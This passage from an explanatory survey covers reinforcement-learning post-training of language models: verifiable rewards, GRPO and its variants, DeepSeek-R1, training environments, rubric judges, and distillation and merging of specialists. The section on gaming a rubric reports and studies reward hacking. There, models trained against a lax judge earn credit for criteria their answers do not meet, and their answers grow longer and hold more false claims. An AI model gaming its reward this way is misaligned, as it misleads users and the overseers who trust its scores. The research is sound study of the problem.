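In Wen and colleagues' control run, rewarding only correct answers made the models less misleading. Such a reward requires a reliable way to check answers. A short program can often do this for math problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests, and RLVR uses problems of this kind.

### The training loop

Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* summarizes the method as a cycle. The current model writes several answers to each problem in a batch, a program checks them, and an update makes those that passed more likely. The cycle repeats with the slightly changed model, often on the same problems.

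One example problem asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model can reason in any way, but it must put its final answer in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting that lets a simple text search find it. The reward is 1 if the box contains 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs the model's program on inputs with known outputs, such as the tenth Fibonacci number, which should be 55. Developers commonly give the reward only if every test passes, though some give partial credit.

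Lambert and the rest of the Tülu 3 team first planned to call the method "RL with ground truth rewards". That name is a poor fit because a programming task has many correct solutions, and tests can confirm one that nobody wrote down in advance.

### Turning passes and failures into an update

PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a second network called a value model, which predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory. DeepSeek argues in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that predicting the reward also gets harder as reasoning gets longer, because the model being trained may later contradict what it wrote at the start.

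Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the value model and compared answers to the same problem with one another. They named the method group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the weight on answer $i$, called its advantage, is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. As in REINFORCE, every token in an answer takes that answer's weight.

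GRPO keeps clipping, PPO's safeguard against large steps. Once an update has raised a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, raising it further in that round doesn't increase the objective.

GRPO's advantage over PPO is mostly that it takes less compute and is easier to use. DeepSeek compared the two on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did much worse than GRPO with one setting at its default value, but nearly matched it after careful tuning.

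### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Strictly, the formula then divides zero by zero, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out.) Such groups are common. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight contain only failures. If it solves a problem 90% of the time, 43% contain only successes. The model therefore learns from problems it sometimes solves, and as it improves, more of the problem set stops contributing to training.

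*DAPO* (2025), an openly published system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, deals with this by discarding uniform groups and sampling more until the batch contains only mixed ones. It also changes three other parts of GRPO.

- **Clipping.** With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which is no limit at all. Likely tokens could therefore become near certain while unlikely ones, which might open a new line of reasoning, barely moved. In the researchers' early runs, a model's answers to the same problem became nearly identical. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28%. DeepSeek had gone much further for R1, setting the same parameter to 10, or 1,000%.
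- **Long answers.** GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens thus gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000, and the researchers saw very long answers fill up with gibberish and repetition. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the batch.
- **Cut-off answers.** An answer that hits the length limit used to count as a failure, even if its reasoning was sound. DAPO uses a penalty that grows gradually over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

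The test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Training Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, with plain GRPO gave 30% accuracy. The researchers then added their changes one at a time. Accuracy rose to 36% when they ignored cut-off answers, 38% with the higher clip, 41% with the gradual length penalty, 42% with the token average, and 50% when they discarded uniform groups. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model. The exam has only 30 problems, so the smaller gains are each worth less than one problem. The researchers added the changes in only one order, so the results don't show what each would do alone.

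Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", removes GRPO's divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation of rewards. Its designers objected to dividing by the standard deviation because it is small when nearly all the answers in a group succeed or nearly all fail. With one success in eight, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the advantages. With four in eight, it is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles them. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the multiplier approaches ten when there is one success in a group of 64 to 128.

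The division also changes the training objective. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) sets out the result for large groups. If $p$ is the model's pass rate on a problem, GRPO effectively raises

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\qquad\text{with slope}\qquad\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

instead of $p$ itself. The slope is 2 at a pass rate of 50%, 3.3 at 10% or 90%, and about 10 at 1%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats the extra weight on very easy and very hard problems as a bias, and recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer without getting more accurate. Extra weight on problems that the model rarely solves could be useful, though, and DAPO kept the division and still got its 20-point gain.

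### From DeepSeekMath to R1

The idea of rewarding correct answers is older than RLVR. In 2022, STaR fine-tuned a model on its own correct worked solutions. DeepSeekMath later used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K's word problems, from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a set of Chinese school problems that the reinforcement learning didn't cover. The reward came from a reward model trained on automatically checked answers, so the method fell between RLHF and RLVR. Shao and colleagues suspected that the training mostly made the model more consistent and gave it little new ability.

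OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, along with a chart, which Lambert reproduces, showing that accuracy on AIME problems rose with the computation spent on training and with that spent on each answer. OpenAI didn't publish how it trained the model. In DeepSeek's later comparison, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME and the full version of o1 solved 79.2%. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, say o1 uses the same base model as GPT-4o. If so, nearly all of that difference came from training after pretraining and from longer answers.

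Tülu 3 followed in November 2024 with a public recipe that used the result of the check directly as the reward and preserved the model's general abilities. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and R1-Zero with a detailed paper, a version of which later appeared in *Nature*.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to test what the reward could do alone. It skipped SFT and trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 base model with GRPO on groups of 16 answers. The model earned reward for a correct result and for putting its reasoning between a pair of marker tags. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when graded on its most common answer over many attempts at each problem. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

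Memorized test questions don't seem to explain much of this gain. V3's training data ran to July 2024, after that year's AIME, so it could have included the questions. DeepSeek deleted documents that shared a ten-word sequence with a test, but says paraphrases could have slipped through. But on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, which took place after the cutoff, R1-Zero scored 88.1%, while the ordinary chat model built on the same base scored 43.2%.

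R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. They probably grew because longer solutions passed more often, as in the parity experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues. The model also began to check its own work. While solving an equation with nested square roots, it stopped, wrote "That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back over its steps. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on and became common after about step 8,000.

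DeepSeek calls this "self-evolution", which slightly overstates it. Longer answers contain more of every word, so length may account for part of the increase. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and the model's accuracy and answer length both jumped. V3's pretraining data also contained a lot of worked mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model had probably seen many examples of self-checking, and the reward made the behavior frequent.

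R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek started from the same base model but alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and tested the model after each stage.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Instruction following (IFEval) | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| SFT on a small set of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
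| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| New SFT from the base model on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with checked answers and reward models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

Training on automatically checked answers raised the AIME score by 15 points, left instruction following unchanged, and slightly lowered the Arena Hard score. The last stage, which added reward models for helpfulness and safety, raised the Arena Hard score by almost 17 points and the AIME score by less than 2, so each reward signal mostly improved what it measured.

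### Why this signal scaled

A developer using RLVR doesn't need a person to judge each answer, and can produce problems in bulk. For R1, DeepSeek used 26,000 math problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some of them generated by computer. When a contest problem came without its hidden tests, a language model wrote programs to generate test inputs, and the developers kept the tests that correct solutions passed and flawed solutions failed. The DAPO team had a language model rewrite questions to have whole-number answers, so that a program could check them without error. For example, a question whose answer had the form (a + √b)/c became one that asked for a + b + c.

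Checked answers also remain a useful reward signal during long training. When DeepSeek trained too long against its helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while the score on programming contests fell, which is the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had measured. DeepSeek therefore used that reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, whereas R1-Zero trained on checked answers for more than 10,000 steps. Lambert notes that RLVR can go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, while SFT usually stops after one or two passes. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning that kept improving a model over a long run. However, checkers also make mistakes, which a model can learn to exploit.

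RLVR may have contributed most by teaching models to use long chains of thought, which can turn extra inference compute into better answers. Some older methods, such as RLHF with PPO, can discourage long answers because each token adds to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. DeepSeek moved this penalty out of the reward and, every 400 steps, replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. RLVR also needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes, which may explain why, as Lambert reports, it seems to have become practical only with the leading models of about 2024.

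Even in mathematics, the method covered only part of the subject. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it had no easy way to check them.

### From problems to environments

At its release, R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek had also done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because running a project's tests took too long. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, R1 scored 49.2%, against 42.0% for the chat model DeepSeek-V3. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition, R1 scored 79.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2%.

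To extend the method to tasks with many steps, a developer has to build an environment, a place where the model can act and a program can check the outcome. NVIDIA, in a guide for developers, lists four components:

- a dataset of tasks;
- a harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results;
- a state, such as the files or records that those commands change;
- a verifier.

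In a software environment, the model reads a bug report, opens files, edits code and runs tests, seeing the result of each command before choosing the next. When it stops or runs out of turns, the verifier runs the project's tests and scores the whole attempt, called a rollout. Training then proceeds as it would for a math problem.

Building these environments takes a lot of work, and language models now do some of it. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, began with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to software, from about 30,000 projects. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each candidate task. A program then ran the tests with and without the real fix, and kept the task only if at least one test failed without the fix and every test that had failed passed with it. This left 21,336 tasks. Other researchers plant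 bugs in working code, which gives them as many tasks as they want. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

Training a model to use websites can require copies of them. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a copy of a site such as DoorDash costs about $20,000, that OpenAI has bought hundreds, and that more than 35 companies sell training environments. Training then extended to office software. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes training a coding model further in an Excel environment, partly to see whether skills learned on code would carry over to spreadsheets.

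The verifier can also reward intermediate steps. NVIDIA's guide describes a coding agent that earns 0.1 for choosing the right tool, 0.3 for passing some of the tests, 1 for finishing, and −1 for an unsafe action. The guide warns that too many intermediate rewards can teach the model to collect them instead of doing the task. It advises developers to start with a simple pass-or-fail reward and to read 50 to 100 scored outputs before training.

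A single training run now mixes many environments. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super with 21 verifiers and 37 datasets, generating about 1.2 million rollouts. Microsoft AI measured a million rollouts from one day of a production run, and Lambert showed the results in his November 2026 talk.

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
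| Math and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A typical software rollout takes 13 times as long as a math one.

### Which steps deserve the credit?

Because GRPO weights all tokens in an answer equally, it needs many samples to favor the steps that helped, and even more when rollouts are longer. A value model could in principle score each token separately, but it would require the extra computing resources that GRPO was designed to save.

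*FIPO* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, proposed a method that needs less computation. To estimate how strongly each token shaped the rest of the answer, the algorithm adds up how much the model's probabilities have shifted on the tokens that follow. Nearby tokens count for more, with an effective horizon of 32 tokens. The algorithm then turns this estimate into a multiplier on the token's GRPO advantage. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment the multiplier stayed between 1 and 1.2, so an influential token was reinforced up to 20% more in a correct answer and penalized up to 20% more in a wrong one.

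Alibaba's Qwen team used FIPO to train Qwen2.5-32B on the same 17,000 problems as DAPO, with the same length limit. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm* reports that the FIPO model scored 56% on the 2024 AIME, with a peak of 58%, compared with 50% for DAPO. On the 2025 exam, it scored 43%, compared with 38%. DAPO's answers leveled off at around 4,000 tokens, while FIPO's passed 10,000. The DAPO model tended to stop at the first answer it found, but the FIPO model learned to check its result by another method, for example by solving an algebra problem again with geometry.

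Better credit assignment may not explain the whole gain. FIPO's answers were more than twice as long, so it used more compute at inference, and six points on a 30-problem exam is about two problems. Training also collapsed at around step 70 without a filter for tokens whose probabilities had moved too far. The Qwen team tested the method only on mathematics, where the model writes each answer in a single turn. It is unclear whether a signal that looks about 32 tokens ahead would help in a software task with 249 turns.

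## Which training signals work without a checkable answer?

Answer keys and test suites can't be used to judge whether medical advice is sound or a long report is good. RLHF covers such requests, but human judges also reward length, flattery and confident mistakes, so researchers have looked for other signals. Some use a language model to grade answers against written criteria. Others hide part of an ordinary document and use the hidden text as the answer. On-policy distillation uses another model's token probabilities as the signal.

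### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, like a teacher's marking scheme. Developers first used rubrics to evaluate language models and later to train them, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, recount. A second language model acts as the judge and decides, criterion by criterion, whether an answer qualifies. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn those decisions into a reward with

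$$r=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. If the only criterion is "matches the answer key", this is RLVR.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies a shortened version of the rubric to two invented answers, one that recommends all 780 mEq at once and one that recommends 150 and explains why.

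| Criterion | Weight | Full dose at once | Partial dose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Says that the test results call for cautious treatment | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
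| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 | 5.0/5.3 = 0.94 |

Gunjal and her colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, prepared about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The baseline was the same training with a judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Rubrics raised the score over this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of using the formula.

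A smaller experiment helps to separate the ingredients. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
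| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone raised the score by almost eight points, and turning it into a rubric added four more. Rubrics written without a reference answer barely beat plain comparison with a reference answer, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as far ahead of it. Much of a rubric's benefit therefore comes from bringing an expert's answer into the reward, and somebody still has to supply that answer.

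Another weakness of the main HealthBench result is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the final test. A model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's grading mistakes would have scored well in both training and testing. The GPQA gain is more trustworthy because that test has an answer key.

### How a model games a rubric

Another group at Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), measured the problem directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

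Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the training judge had just started to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the newly earned reward was for things the panel couldn't find in the answers. The training reward kept rising, while the panel's score leveled off. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters behaved the same way on the medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

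In a third of the 53,447 mistakes, the judge credited a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. In a fifth, the answer was only on the right topic. One criterion in the bicarbonate rubric requires the answer to show the steps *and* note the lower dose. A lax judge would credit the full-dose answer for its steps and raise its reward from 0.32 to 0.45. Both training judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other.

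A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves things out. On the medical questions, a panel compared the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

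A likely reason is that rubrics mostly list what an answer should contain. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require a claim to be true, or something to be absent, carried 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. The answers also grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is a correlation, and the researchers ran each training setup only once. But Gunjal's group had already found a hint of the same problem. When they removed the criteria that describe mistakes to avoid, the HealthBench score didn't change. They suggest that language models are bad at writing such criteria because it requires anticipating how an answer will go wrong.

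HealthBench's rubrics also put most of their weight (76.1%) on things to include. A higher HealthBench score therefore doesn't show whether the answers got better overall, and the same is true of the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to tell when training has stopped helping. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collect its answers, and measure how much less probable the same answers would be without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's score peaked, although the training reward was still rising. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, without the expense of a panel.

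Developers can reduce the judge's mistakes by giving it fewer decisions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this at Huawei for questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model copies the value out of the answer and a program compares it with the right one. This model doesn't see the right value, so it can't fill it in by mistake. A judge scores only the criteria that need interpretation. An answer that fails an essential criterion gets no reward, however many minor ones it meets.

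Yu and colleagues built 1,000 bad answers to test the grader. Without the program, it wrongly gave credit to 15.1% of the answers that never stated a conclusion and to 21.2% of those written to fool it. With the program, these rates fell to 11.5% and 18.0%, and accuracy on normal answers hardly changed. Training Qwen3-VL-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model that handles images, with this reward raised its average on 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Plain RLVR reached 76.4 to 77.4. For both methods, they reported whichever saved version scored best on those same 15 benchmarks, which biases the results upward. They didn't compare their method with an ordinary rubric reward in training. The program also can't check for criteria that nobody wrote down.

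### Using ordinary text as the answer key

Any document can supply answers to train on, because a developer can hide the next part and have the model predict it. Pretraining does this one token at a time, without letting the model reason first. Three methods from 2025 let the model write a chain of thought before predicting, and reward it if the chain of thought helps it predict the text.

Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), which Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) developed at Microsoft Research and Peking University, has the simplest reward. The model reasons before guessing how a text continues, and the reward is 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the hidden continuation and 0 otherwise. Many tokens are easy to guess without reasoning, so a small model first picks out the positions where the next token is uncertain.

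NVIDIA's method gives partial credit. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a thought $c$ by how much it raises the log-probability of the true next token $x_t$:

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log \bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\bar p$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without thinking. If the true token has a probability of 0.1 without the thought and 0.3 with it, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.10. A thought that lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.1 gets −1.10. Under RPT, a thought that makes the right token three times as likely gets no reward unless the model then guesses correctly. The average reward in RLP equals the reduction in loss from thinking, relative to the copy that doesn't think, so the method stays close to the pretraining objective.

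In Tencent's version, *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (RLPT; Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model predicts a whole sentence, either the next one or one missing from the middle. A judge model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the real text, because requiring an exact match would reject correct predictions that are worded differently. The reward therefore depends again on a judge that can make mistakes.

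Each of the three groups then put its model and a comparison model through the same further training. The table shows the new method's lead over the comparison model, in percentage points, before and after that training.

| Method and model | Measure | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPT, 14 billion parameters | 200 reasoning questions | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| RLP, 1.7 billion | Average of math and science tests | 5.2 | 2.6 |
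| RLP, 12 billion | Average of math and science tests | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| RLPT, 4 billion | AIME 2024 | 6.6 | 2.3 |

Most of the lead from RLP and RLPT disappears once both the model trained with either method and its baseline have had ordinary post-training. The clearest case is the 12-billion-parameter model, whose average RLP raised from 42.8% to 61.3% using only 250 million tokens of text. The model could not have learned enough science from so little text to explain that gain. It probably learned to think before answering, which post-training also teaches. A lead of two or three points remained after post-training.

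RPT kept its lead, but the test is weak. The starting model was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that could already reason at length, and the training text was 4,428 competition problems with solutions. RPT did improve the prediction of ordinary tokens. On the hardest positions, accuracy rose from 20.4% without thinking to 23.8% with it, but thinking took much more computation.

The most serious objection to the whole idea may be the amount of computation it takes. RLP worked best with 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, so the model may write some 33,000 tokens to learn from a single token of real text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues made this feasible only by choosing one token at random in each document. Even so, they estimate that training on 170 million tokens of text took as much computation as ordinary pretraining on 6 billion. At that scale, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged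 43.4% after RLP, compared with 38.0% after ordinary pretraining with the same amount of computation. In their own comparison on this model, RLP also beat RPT, by 42.9% to 35.7% at equal computation.

The largest model in any of the three papers has 14 billion parameters, and each method starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary pretraining. The results therefore don't show that the approach works at frontier scale, or that it could replace pretraining on next-token prediction. For their mathematics experiments, Li and colleagues also added selected question-and-answer data to the ordinary training text.

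### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

When a developer already has a model that does a task well, that model may be the cheapest source of training signal. The older method is to collect this teacher's answers and train a student model on them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ordinary distillation gives the student more information by training it to match the probability the teacher gave to every token in the vocabulary, not only the token the teacher chose. In both cases, the student trains on text it didn't write. If it later makes an arithmetic mistake on the third line of its own solution, the teacher's neat solutions may never have shown it a similar situation.

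On-policy distillation has the student write the answer. The teacher then reads it and gives its own probabilities for every next token, including after the slip, where a good teacher might put a high probability on "wait". The student minimizes

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{q(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

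where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $q$ is the teacher, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The inner sum is the reverse KL divergence, "reverse" because the student's probabilities do the weighting and not the teacher's. The direction matters. Suppose the teacher considers two words equally good and the student always picks the first. The reverse divergence is ln 2, about 0.69, while the forward one is infinite because the student never writes the second word. If instead the teacher accepts only the first word and the student splits evenly, the reverse divergence is infinite and the forward one is 0.69. So the reverse loss mainly punishes the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't write, and is lenient if the student leaves out some of the teacher's alternatives. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, adds a practical reason for the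 choice, which is that an average over the student's probabilities fits text that the student has sampled.

Where RLVR gives a long software attempt a single score, a teacher can comment on each token the student wrote.

### Why labs train specialists and merge them

A reward mostly improves what it measures, so training on one kind of task tends to produce a specialist. The Allen Institute for AI used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Olmo 3 7B, one on math and one on code. The math version scored 43.3% on the 2025 AIME, a math competition, and 71.3% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. The code version scored 30.0% on AIME and 86.0% on HumanEval+.

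A lab can mix all the rewards in one long run, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Super, or train specialists in separate runs and combine them with on-policy distillation. Separate runs let each team choose its own data, reward and stopping point, and short tasks don't have to share a batch with long ones. During distillation, each specialist teaches a shared student on its own kind of problem, and the student is the same size as each teacher. NVIDIA merged specialists this way for Nemotron 3 Ultra, as other labs did for MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4. For areas that no specialist covered, NVIDIA used an earlier version of the student as a teacher so that the model wouldn't forget them.

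Company reports describe these pipelines but rarely test why they work, according to *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a November study led by the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The researchers trained six specialists from one 35-billion-parameter model, for skills such as instruction following, image perception and general reasoning. Large-scale SFT followed by reinforcement learning moved each specialist far from the starting model. The researchers then tried to put the skills back into one model. In the table, "recovered" means the share of the specialists' average gain that the merged model kept.

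| Method | Average score | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.1 | 0% |
| SFT on the specialists' correct answers | 70.5 | 10.7% |
| Averaging the weights of all the models | 71.0 | 24.1% |
| Matching probabilities on the specialists' text | 71.0 | 24.2% |
| Basic on-policy distillation | 71.2 | 30.0% |
| Best weight-merging method | 71.6 | 42.3% |
| Strongest earlier distillation recipe | 73.0 | 79.8% |
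| Full new recipe | 73.6 | 97.0% |
| Each specialist in its own area | 73.7 | 100% |

Having the student write its own text raised recovery only from 24.2% to 30.0% by itself. Most of the gain came from the rest of the recipe. The student starts from an average of its own weights and the specialists', which brings it closer to all its teachers. It trains on problems that a specialist solves and the starting model doesn't. Each specialist counts equally in the loss, because otherwise the ones that write long answers dominate. A frozen copy of the starting average serves as an extra teacher and keeps the student from drifting. With all four in place, the main stage recovered 91.3%. It recovered 71.4% without the averaged start, 77.4% with random problems, 60.7% when every token counted equally, and 60.8% without the frozen copy. A short second stage on the one skill that still lagged added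 the last few points.

The recovery percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The specialists outscored the starting model by 3.6 points, so one benchmark point equals 28 percentage points of recovery. In addition, four of the six skills were measured only on private company tests. The recipe's lead was much smaller in a fully public setting with five specialists built from a 4-billion-parameter model, where it recovered 97.5% and the strongest earlier recipe recovered 94.1%.

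### Merging without training

Other researchers have nearly managed the merger without training at all. In October 2026, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, combined the two Olmo specialists by solving an equation for each layer of the network. Most layers multiply an input $x$ by a matrix of weights. The new matrix should produce the math specialist's output on inputs from math answers and the code specialist's output on inputs from code, or as near to both as possible:

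$$W^*=\arg\min_W \sum_d \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_d}\lVert Wx-W_d\,x\rVert^2$$

Here $W_d$ is specialist $d$'s matrix, and $\mu_d$ is the mix of inputs that the layer receives while that specialist reads its own answers. This least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, has an exact solution. The researchers had each specialist answer 256 practice problems, kept the good answers (175 in math and 92 in code), ran each specialist over them once, and solved for the weights. The procedure took a few GPU-hours per specialist.

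The merged model averaged 61.1% on seven math and code benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for the math specialist, 53.6% for the code specialist, and 31.6% for the base model. Yang and colleagues emphasize that the merged model beats both specialists on average, but that is partly because each specialist is poor at the other's subject. Using the right specialist for each benchmark would average 62.8%, and the merged model kept about 94% of that gain over the base model. The largest loss was on the 2025 AIME, where the merged model scored 38.3% and the math specialist 43.3%.

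This seems to contradict the Kuaishou result, in which averaging weights recovered only 24%. However, the Olmo merger used the specialists' own answers to decide which weights mattered. Reinforcement learning alone had barely changed the Olmo specialists' weights, typically by about one step of the 16-bit number format that stores them, while Kuaishou's specialists had also been through large-scale SFT. Merging weights may nearly suffice for specialists that have changed little from their shared starting model, but the Olmo study tested only two specialists, on one small model.

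### What a teacher can't supply

A student model can match its teacher's probabilities closely and still be worse at solving problems. When Kuaishou's student practiced on random problems, it matched its teachers more closely but recovered less of their ability, probably because student and teacher already agreed on most of those problems. In the Olmo merger, a few of the math specialist's answers ended in endless repetition and were so long that they supplied a large share of the tokens. With these answers included, the merged model still followed the specialist almost token for token, but on the 2025 AIME it did no better than a cruder merger that added up the two specialists' weight changes. Removing the repetitive answers closed the gap to the specialist when both ran in the same number format.

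The loss also doesn't measure whether an answer is right. It reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, mistakes included, so it provides no signal for further improvement. Distillation from a stronger model can help a student solve a wider range of problems, but it requires training the stronger model first. A student with several teachers can slightly outperform one of them, perhaps because skills from one area help in another. In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, the merged model beat the image-perception specialist by 62.9 to 61.6 and finished less than a point behind each of the other five specialists.

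## What happens when the automatic checker is wrong?

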